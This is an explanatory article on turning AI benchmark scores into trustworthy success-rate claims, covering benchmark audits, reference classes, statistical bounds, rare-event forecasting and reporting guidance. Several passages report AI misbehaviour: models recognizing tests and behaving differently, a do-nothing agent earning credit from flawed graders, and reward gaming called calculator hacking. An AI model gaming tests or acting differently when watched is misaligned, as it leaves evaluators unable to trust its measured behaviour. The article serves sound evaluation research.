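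Audits like these take a lot of work. The engineers' part of the SWE-bench Pro audit alone took 1,430 reviews. Building SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100, with three experts checking each of 1,699 candidates, and still left the faults that OpenAI later found. Some checks take much less work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that only repeated each task's instructions. Some marking programs gave it credit, which exposed defects in them. When evaluators strengthen a test, they should run it on the saved work of every system in the comparison, including old ones, or the correction will penalize only the newest.

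### Work that passes the tests but not the users

Even a sound test may not check everything a user cares about. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes to the code), most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

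The reviewers in METR's study also looked at 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. On average, the merge rates were 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. A team with equally strict reviewers should expect a rate closer to the unadjusted one. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but didn't meet the project's standards for style and quality.

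Each model had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a rejected patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, and found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. This conflicts with OpenAI's audit less than it appears to, because OpenAI studied the tasks that were hardest for its model, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

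Merge rates in real projects can also mislead, even though they seem to measure acceptance more directly. A high rate may mean only that nobody except the person running the agent looked at the changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes that coding agents had proposed to make software faster. Maintainers accepted 64% of them in small repositories and 44% in large ones. In 81 to 95% of the merged cases for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person running the agent also approved the change. Of 306 changes that people merged for their own agents, 209 were merged within an hour, nearly all without a written comment.

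AI reviewers are cheaper than maintainers but miss many faulty patches. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 review a set of patches, 55 of which had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stronger ones. It accepted 67% of those 55 at low effort and 45% at high effort. They add that for 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stronger test checked, so some of these acceptances may have been correct.

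The most dependable remedy is to have intended users judge a random sample of the work that passes the tests. Suppose an agent passes on 80% of a company's tasks, and the company's engineers accept 30 of 50 sampled passing results. If they would reject everything that fails the tests, the estimated success rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The sample of 50 alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

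### Models that recognize a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This risk matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether the model follows safety rules, because detecting a test can't give a model a skill it lacks.

The most visible sign that a model recognizes a test is a statement that it thinks it is in one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats the frequency of such statements as a lower bound, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning make such statements less than 1% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to look for recognition there. For every model, the classifier scored a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen prompt from ordinary use more than 70% of the time, where chance would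 be 50%.

A difference in internal activity doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats whether a model recognizes a test and whether that changes its behavior as separate questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model stated too often that it was being tested. Evaluators can reduce this problem by taking their prompts from real use, and can look for what remains by comparing behavior in tests with behavior after release.

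### Hidden datasets

An evaluator who keeps the test items secret prevents developers from training on them. In July 2026, NIST launched a program to run such tests, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organizations submit an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with their uncertainty. AITE started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. The *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

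Outsiders can't inspect secret test items for faults. OpenAI found the problems in SWE-bench by reading the instructions and tests, which only NIST and the data's owner could do for a dataset in AITE. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selection from inflating results. A developer who submits ten variants and advertises the best one will overstate its success rate whether the benchmark is secret or public.

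### Replaying real conversations

Companies with existing users can build a test from what those users asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off at a certain point, and has the new model write the next reply. It then counts how often the replies contain various kinds of undesired behavior and uses those rates to predict the rates after release.

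In a study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that when the frequency of a kind of behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predicting the actual rates was harder. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors as roughly a factor of 10. With an error of a factor of 1.5, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be predicted as 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

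The method used roughly 1.3 million conversations, more than most organizations have. They came only from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and other users may ask for different things. Because the earlier part of each conversation is fixed, the simulation also can't show how people would respond to the new model or what new work they would give it. The study predicts how often a model behaves badly, but a company could use the same procedure to estimate how often it succeeds if it could grade the replies.

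### Field trials

A field trial lets people use the system for their own purposes before a full release. NIST (2025) compared this with fixed prompts in the pilot of its ARIA program, which tested a trip planner, a meal planner, and an application that discussed television series without giving away the plot. The fixed tests used three to eight prompts per application. In the field test, people chose their own questions within the same scenario and stopped when they had what they needed.

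NIST scored each application's risk from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest). The field scores combine users' ratings with trained annotators' judgments, and the annotators answered more questions about the field test than about the fixed prompts. The last column therefore averages only the scores from the five annotator questions used in both tests.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Field test, full score | Field test, same five questions |
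|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The fixed prompts made the trip planner look safer than it was in the field and the meal planner look much riskier. The choice of prompts may explain this, since several of the meal planner's eight prompts concerned allergies, celiac disease or raw meat. No single correction would fix all three scores, because the errors run in both directions. For the television guide, most of the gap comes from users' ratings and the additional questions. An evaluator who compared only the full scores would miss this.

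The whole pilot, including deliberate attacks on the applications, produced 508 conversations, and seven annotators made 1,582 sets of judgments about them. That is a lot of work for three applications, and the scores still aren't success rates. So a company running its own trial should record whether each task succeeded, using the marking rule from its benchmark.

### Comparing predictions with results after release

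Before release, an evaluator should write down the predicted success rate for each kind of task and the expected mix of tasks. The insurer in the earlier example expected the assistant to answer about 71% of emails correctly. Suppose staff grade the assistant's answers to a random sample of 400 emails in the first month and find that 64% are correct. The standard error is 2.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

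| Emails (invented) | Predicted share | Predicted success | Observed share | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 60% | 81% | 50% | 81% |
| With images | 40% | 55% | 50% | 47% |

If the success rates had matched the predictions, the observed mixture of emails would have given an overall rate of 68%. The change in mixture therefore accounts for nearly 3 of the roughly 7 points by which the overall rate fell short, and the insurer can correct for it by reweighting. The other 4 points come from emails with images, where the assistant did worse than the tests implied. The insurer should read the failures among those emails to find out whether the images differ from the ones in the tests or the staff are marking more strictly. Staff who edit replies before sending them should mark the assistant's original version.

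### Where tests and use have agreed

A score can be wrong as a success rate and still be useful for comparing models. When Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded items, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written items, the correlation was 0.972. Leaked items had little effect on the order because no family of models had benefited much more than the others. These were older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result might not hold for current ones. The study also compared tests with other tests rather than with performance in real use.

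METR's maintainers, whose reviews are closer to real work, accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as expected from the benchmark. But they accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though fewer of Opus 4's patches failed the tests. METR still treats benchmarks as one piece of evidence about usefulness.

OpenAI has also measured how often its models misbehaved on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared the results with the rates in its own products. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. A predicted rate of 1 in 1,000 could thus mean an actual rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 11,000. This is precise enough to decide which kinds of failure to watch most closely, but far too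 imprecise for an insurer that needs to know whether its assistant gets 5% or 10% of replies wrong. Outside evaluators can run such a test without access to a company's logs.

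## Supporting claims of very high reliability

A claim that a system succeeds 99.9% of the time usually rests on tests in which it rarely failed. The choice of reference class matters most in these cases. If an agent fails 60 of 600 tasks, the evaluator can see which ones it failed and divide the tasks accordingly. If it fails none, its success rate is 100% in every possible class, so the results can't show which features of a task matter. The results for each class then differ only in the number of tasks, which determines how high the true failure rate could still be.

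### The bound after no failures

Write q for the failure rate. If the tasks are independent draws from the task population, the chance of completing all n of them is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Solving for n gives the number of tasks needed to support a claim.

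| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A system can dependably pass such a test only if its true failure rate is far below the claimed limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the last row, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without a failure.

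### Six hundred tasks or sixty

Suppose the insurer's assistant has answered 600 test emails without an error, 60 of them about disputed claims. The insurer wants to know how often the assistant will get disputes wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.5% if the insurer counts all 600 emails, but 4.9% if it counts only the 60 about disputes.

The 0.5% bound applies to a stream of emails in which one in ten is a dispute. It doesn't apply to disputes alone, because all the failures might occur on disputes. In that case, an overall failure rate of 0.5% would mean a 5% failure rate on disputes, almost the same as the narrow bound.

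To use the pooled figure for disputes, the insurer needs evidence that disputes are no harder for the assistant than other emails. The clean record on disputes isn't enough, because an assistant that got 2% of them wrong would still have a 30% chance of answering 60 in a row correctly. The evidence could come from an earlier version of the assistant, if it made many mistakes and made them at the same rate on disputes as on other emails. The insurer could also make both kinds of email harder until the assistant starts to fail, and check whether it fails sooner on disputes.

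Even for the whole stream, 600 related emails provide less evidence than 600 independent ones. Suppose writers produced them from 120 templates, five from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for clustered items, the 600 emails count as about 200 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the assistant always handles all five emails from a template the same way, the 600 count as only 120, and the bound is 2.5%.

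The insurer can't estimate this correlation from results that contain no failures. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

### Borrowing from an earlier version

As in partial pooling, the insurer can give related evidence partial weight, in this case by building it into the prior distribution. A convenient prior for a failure rate is the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which works like a record of *a* failures and *b* successes. New failures are added to *a* and new successes to *b*. Under Beta(1, 1), all failure rates are equally plausible before any results are seen.

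Suppose the previous version of the assistant got 5 of 1,000 disputes wrong, and the new one has answered 60 without an error. The table starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and gives the old results different weights.

| Weight on the old results (invented) | Distribution after the 60 new tests | Expected failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 61) | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| One fifth | Beta(2, 260) | 0.8% | 1.8% |
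| Full | Beta(6, 1056) | 0.6% | 1.0% |

When the old version's results get full weight, they supply nearly all the evidence. The bound would be 1.05% without any tests of the new version, and the new version's 60 clean answers lower it only to 0.99%. An insurer who reports the last row is mostly assuming that the update did no harm.

The same distributions also give the chance that the next m tasks all succeed, which is b/(b + m) for Beta(1, b). After 60 correct answers, and without using results from the old version, b is 61, so the chance that the next 60 answers are all correct is 61/121, or about 50%.

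The weight that old results deserve depends on how much changed between versions. Some evidence comes from OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, in which Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a simple forecast that each kind of misbehavior would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in the preceding model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better on average. Frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of those. An earlier version's failure rate is therefore a good starting point when behavior is stable, but an evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which behaviors will change.

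### Using a range of priors

Reasonable people could disagree about whether the old results deserve a weight of one fifth or full weight. They can report the full range of upper bounds, here 1.0% to 1.8%, instead of settling on one prior.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* estimates reliability across many kinds of task at once. It pools related kinds, such as two sorts of programming, through a shared Beta prior. The assessor gives ranges for the prior's average and strength, such as a success rate between 80% and 90%, held with as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would justify. The method estimates reliability under many priors within those ranges, weighting the kinds of task by the operational profile, and reports the lowest and highest estimates.

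The paper tested the method on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. Given the correct profile and between 100 and 1,000 results for each of four kinds of task, the method produced central estimates from 57.4% to 58.2%. Using a separate Beta(1, 1) prior for each kind gave 57.8%, which is within that range, so the more elaborate method mainly showed how much the choice of prior mattered. With ten times as much data, two of the three sets of central estimates lie partly or wholly outside their reported 90% intervals. Those figures must contain a mistake, because this can't happen if the estimates and intervals come from the same distributions. The simulation also provides little evidence about claims of 99.9% reliability, because a system that fails about four tasks in ten produces many failures to estimate from.

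A more cautious approach reports only the worst answer in the range. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask assessors to state only the beliefs they have strong evidence for, then find the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favorable prediction. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an agent's failure rate is at most 0.1% and has no view about the other 10%. After 600 failure-free tasks, the worst prior assigns that 10% to a failure rate of about 0.26%. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the tests, while a lower one would make later failures less likely. Under this prior, the chance that the next 100 tasks all succeed is 90%. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, that chance is 87%.

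If the assessor starts with no confidence, the worst-case answer is zero however many tests the agent passes, so the method depends on evidence for the assessor's starting belief. Salako and Muhammad mention successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. For a language model, evidence of successful operation is easier to obtain than a detailed analysis, because the model's internals are hard to interpret.

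### Label errors and platinum benchmarks

A test for rare failures also needs nearly perfect marking. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a system that fails 0.1% of the time will appear to fail about ten times as often. Developers often dismiss the last few errors on an old benchmark as labeling mistakes, which can hide real failures.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this explanation on samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong reference answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They call the revised benchmarks platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

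Faulty questions had caused many of the apparent failures. After the cleaning, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. But the remaining errors were real. Most of the models, for instance, failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink. They had to identify whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

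The cleaned sets also revealed failures concentrated in very narrow classes of problems, which a broad error rate would not show. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made only 5 errors on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, or 1.8%, but on division problems it sometimes rounded up an answer that was already a whole number. In a problem about seating students on buses, the division came to exactly 737, but the model answered 738. When Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event in more than 85% of generated examples.

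Even a perfect score on a platinum benchmark supports only a modest claim. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, made no errors on the 100 questions of one arithmetic set, which puts an upper bound of 3.0% on its error rate. It also made no errors on three other arithmetic sets, and pooling all four gives 694 questions and lowers the bound to 0.4%. But this pool leaves out GSM8K, on which o1 made two errors. If the four sets were chosen because o1 made no errors on them, the bound would be too low, because the reference class would depend on the results.

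All the models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts don't describe current models. Later models' scores on the original questions are hard to interpret because, without similar cleaning, it's unclear how many of the errors were the model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 90% on yes-or-no reading questions from BoolQ in the study of imprecise probability. Even the cleaned sets may contain bad questions, because Vendrow and colleagues didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the reference answer.

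### Extrapolating to the number of queries in use

Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they are too rare to appear in any affordable test. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with a billion users running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure could still occur many times. Showing directly that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tasks without a failure.

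In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, which gives more information than recording whether one answer was harmful. They then track how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows, and extrapolate the trend.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and one query in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have roughly a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, although every query in a test of 1,000 may have looked safe.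 In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest test queries, so a few unusual ones can change the forecast considerably.

They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Anthropic models from 2024. With 900 test queries, 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In a wider set of tests, which used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in these tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

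Many small risks can also add up. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. A forecast for only the riskiest query would not include this combined risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast it too.

Newer methods aim to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. It weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, which corrects for how often the unsafe version produces harmful answers. The paper reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful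 answer.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer. Suppose the original model gives one such answer with probability 1 in 10,000, but the unsafe version does so with probability 1 in a million. A sample of 500 from the unsafe version will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be too low. If the answer does appear, its weight of 100 alone raises the estimated probability by 20 percentage points. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

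All these techniques estimate risk for the queries an evaluator supplies. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Their experiments drew both from the same generated pool, so they don't test what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt to the model. An evaluator who extrapolates from routine emails to a million disputes would be using the wrong reference class, even if the method were precise.

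Replaying real conversations helps with this, but matching the queries isn't enough. Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting the rate of calculator hacking, a way for a model to game its training rewards. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high, which is a larger error than the tenfold one The Daily Pac reported. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the use of older conversations would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. A developer who wants to claim a very low failure rate for an agent therefore has to reproduce its tools as carefully as its users' requests.

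## Reporting the choice and judging someone else's

A published success rate helps other people only if they can work out what the rate would be for their own tasks. The simplest way to enable this is to print several estimates from the same results side by side, along with the models and tasks chosen for each.

### One agent in four rows

The invented agent attempted 400 tasks once each. It completed 90% of the 200 short ones, 60% of the 120 medium ones and 20% of the 80 long ones. Two companies are considering it, and it is worth using at each company only if it completes at least 60% of that company's tasks.

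| Target (invented) | Weights (short / medium / long) | Main assumption | Estimate (95% interval) | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own 400 tasks | 50 / 30 / 20% | Attempts are independent | 67% (63–71%) | Whether an update has made the agent worse |
| All tasks the benchmark's writers might have produced | About 50 / 30 / 20%, judging by the sample | The 400 tasks are a random draw | 67% (62–72%) | Whether to publish a claim about tasks of this kind |
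| Company with mostly long tasks | 20 / 30 / 50% | Weights are right, and success at each length matches the benchmark | 46% (41–51%) | Whether this company should use the agent (no) |
| Company with mostly short tasks | 80 / 15 / 5% | Same as above | 82% (78–86%) | Whether this company should use the agent (yes) |

The two companies get opposite answers from the same results only because their weights differ. If the evaluator published only the 67%, the company with mostly long tasks would probably adopt an agent that fails more than half of them.

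The intervals account for sampling error but not for the chance that an assumption is wrong. The evaluator should therefore also report how much each estimate would change if its assumption were wrong. For example, if the agent succeeded on 10% of long tasks instead of 20%, the first company's estimate would fall to 41%, as calculated earlier. The interval in the top row also assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent, and it is somewhat too wide if they aren't.

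Reporting the success rate for each task length lets readers calculate the rate for their own mix of tasks. A third company with equal numbers of short, medium and long tasks would get 57%, just below the threshold. The evaluator should also state the system configuration and the marking rule, because changing either could change all four rows.

### One class or a range

A company that doesn't know which of the two workloads its own will resemble can fix the class in advance, based on the decision it faces. If it is deciding whether to hand over next year's repairs, the class is next year's repairs, weighted by how often each kind is likely to come up. This gives a single estimate, and nobody can pick the class for its score. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration, which means agreeing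 on objectives and methods before collecting data. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. But a class that suits one decision may not suit another reader's, and it may contain very few tested tasks.

The company could instead report the range over all defensible classes, which here is 46% to 82%. That range would settle the decision if the company needed a success rate of only 40%, but not if it needed 60%.

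The range also grows as people propose more classes, partly because small classes give extreme results by chance. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing each task, and an evaluator divides 200 tasks into 20 classes of ten. On average, the lowest success rate in any class will be about 31% and the highest about 87%. Before looking at the results, the evaluator should set a minimum number of tasks per class and require a reason to think that each class matters.

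### Calibration on many classes at once

A more ambitious approach replaces the single success rate with a prediction for each task. Let f(x) be the predicted probability that the agent completes task x. The predictions are consistent with a class S, to within a margin ε, if

|average of f(x) over S − success rate over S| ≤ ε

Predictions that meet this condition for every class on a list are multicalibrated with respect to that list. The classes can overlap, so the list could include both Python tasks and tasks with long error logs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. They showed that such predictions always exist and that a modest amount of data is enough to find them if no class is too rare.

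Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that the reference class problem becomes less serious when someone makes many predictions. If two sets of predictions fit the data equally well but often disagree, the cases where they disagree form a new class, and at least one set must be wrong about it.

In this invented example, each kind of task makes up a quarter of the workload. One predictor uses only a task's length, and the other uses only whether the software is documented.

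| Kind of task (invented) | Predicted from length | Predicted from documentation | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, documented | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Short, undocumented | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Long, documented | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Long, undocumented | 30% | 40% | 10% |

Both predictors are right about the workload as a whole (55%), and each is right about the classes it uses. Roth and Tolbert's procedure first finds the tasks where the predictions differ by more than a chosen margin, say 20 points. It then separates the tasks where the first predictor is higher from those where the second is.

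On short, undocumented tasks, the predictions are 80% and 40%, so one of them must be off by at least 20 points, whatever the actual rate is. The actual rate is 70%, so the evaluator raises the 40% to 70%. On long, documented tasks, the actual rate is 50% and both predictions are off by 20 points, so the evaluator moves both to 50%. Each correction lowers a predictor's mean squared error, which is the average of (f(x) − outcome)², with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Since that error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop.

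The two predictors now agree to within ten points on every kind of task, but that doesn't prove they are right. They still predict that the agent will complete 30% and 40% of long, undocumented tasks, when it completes only 10%. To find this error, the evaluator would have to add long, undocumented tasks as a class.

The procedure also needs a lot of data. Leaving out constant factors, the number of graded cases it requires is

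√E × ln(1/δ) / ε^3.5

where E is the initial squared error and δ is the chance that the procedure fails. Roth and Tolbert give an example with E = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Getting two predictors to agree to within five points on 95% of cases then takes up to about 34,000 graded cases.

An evaluator of the invented 400-task agent would need more cases, about 50,000, because predicting 67% for every task gives a squared error of 0.22. With 400 tasks, the formula allows agreement to within about 20 points on 80% of tasks. More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't help, because the procedure needs new cases from the workload. An insurer that receives 100,000 emails a year might eventually grade enough of them, but agent benchmarks are far too small.

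Even 50,000 graded cases wouldn't settle what to expect in a single unusual case. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether we class him as an attendee, a former scout or a Canadian, and there is nobody else like him to check. A bank has the same problem when it is about to let an agent move all its records to a new system, a job the agent will do only once.

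Roth and Tolbert accept that their method can't solve this. They also reject Buchholz's suggestion that neural networks can sometimes avoid the problem, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same person.

Fixing the class in advance is the best of these approaches for most decisions about whether to use an agent. A range is more useful in a published evaluation because its readers have different workloads. Multicalibration is worthwhile when a company has to decide, task by task, whether to send work to the agent or to a person.

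### From a score to a decision

The choice of reference class is one of several assumptions needed to base a decision on a benchmark score. Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026) adapts a theory from psychological testing to set out these assumptions as a chain of inferences. In their account, one failed inference can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
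|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The system would score about the same on unlimited items of the same kind | Items are independent of the system, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and the score is informative about other measures |
| Conceptualization | It would do as well at the task the benchmark is named after | Items capture the task and its varieties, and the measure reflects success at it |
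| Predictability | No system could do much better | The systems tested are varied, data are plentiful, and the relevant features were recorded |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

A claim needs only the inferences that lead to its conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise evaluators to define the conclusion, list its conditions, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

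Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, an image classification benchmark from 2009. When researchers rebuilt its test set in 2019, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Later work with different image sets, including a study from 2026, also found that scores dropped sharply while rankings stayed stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the conclusion to rankings. Rankings are enough for tracking progress, but a reliability claim depends on the absolute success rate, which didn't carry over to the new images.

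### The chain applied to a chemistry benchmark

Claims about a benchmark can easily go further than its results support, as DualChem shows. Scale AI developed it with a NIST center in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 models, and the best answered about 67% correctly. A Scale executive described the benchmark as a tool for governments to assess AI risk, and its research lead said the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice.

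The generalization inference is fairly well supported. Scale kept the questions private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score of 67% is about four points, although the best of 30 scores is probably partly due to luck. Experts curated the questions, so nobody can say exactly which wider population they represent. Supporting extrapolation would require results for the same models on other chemistry tests.

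Conceptualization is the weakest step, because accuracy measures what the model knows, whereas uplift is the difference the model makes to what a person can do. Suppose novices complete 30% of a laboratory procedure correctly with a search engine and 35% with a model. The uplift is five points, even if the model answers 67% of the questions correctly. Measuring uplift requires a study with human participants. NIST sought comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift in November 2026, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

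Using the score to justify a decision would require still more evidence. A government that restricted every model scoring above 60% would be treating knowledge of harmless procedures the same as knowledge of dangerous ones. FedScoop also reports that models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dual-use, a finding that bears more directly on safeguards.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the best of about 30 models correctly answered roughly two-thirds of DualChem's 600 expert-curated questions on dual-use chemistry. This makes DualChem useful for deciding which models to include in an uplift study, but it doesn't measure uplift.

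### What official guidance asks evaluators to state

NIST's main guidance on running benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary and was still a draft when the international network cited it in July 2026. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft groups its practices into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting results.

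The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. It asks evaluators to state why they are running the test, exactly what they are measuring, and which aspects they have left out. It also asks them to record the model version, the provider, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on, and to report the uncertainty and how they combined repeated attempts.

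These details would let a reader fill in much of the four-row table, but not the weights for each use. The network's document does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes evaluations of agents, although the network says many of the practices apply to them. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance and still publish 67% without warning the company whose tasks are mostly long.

If evaluators adjust prompts or settings to get better results, the network recommends using separate items for the final score, typically 20 to 30% of the total. Scoring on fewer items makes the estimate noticeably less precise. For the invented agent, 100 of the 400 tasks might be left, including 20 long ones, and the interval for the company with mostly long tasks would widen from 41–51% to about 36–56%. The network calls the 20 to 30% range a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of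 items matters more.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare benchmarks before relying on them. Its system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 precautions against them. Experts estimate how severe each problem is and how much each precaution reduces the problem's severity or likelihood. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes.

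For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like. This problem has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk then converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, including how well the benchmark covers its subject and how long it is likely to remain useful.

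All 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored had significant weaknesses. The science benchmark GPQA scored 70 for correctness but only 5 for longevity, largely because its questions are public. For 16 of the 26, the builders had taken no precaution against defining the task too broadly to cover the intended use. Builders can reduce this risk by narrowing their claims, for instance from "coding" to "writing short Python functions".

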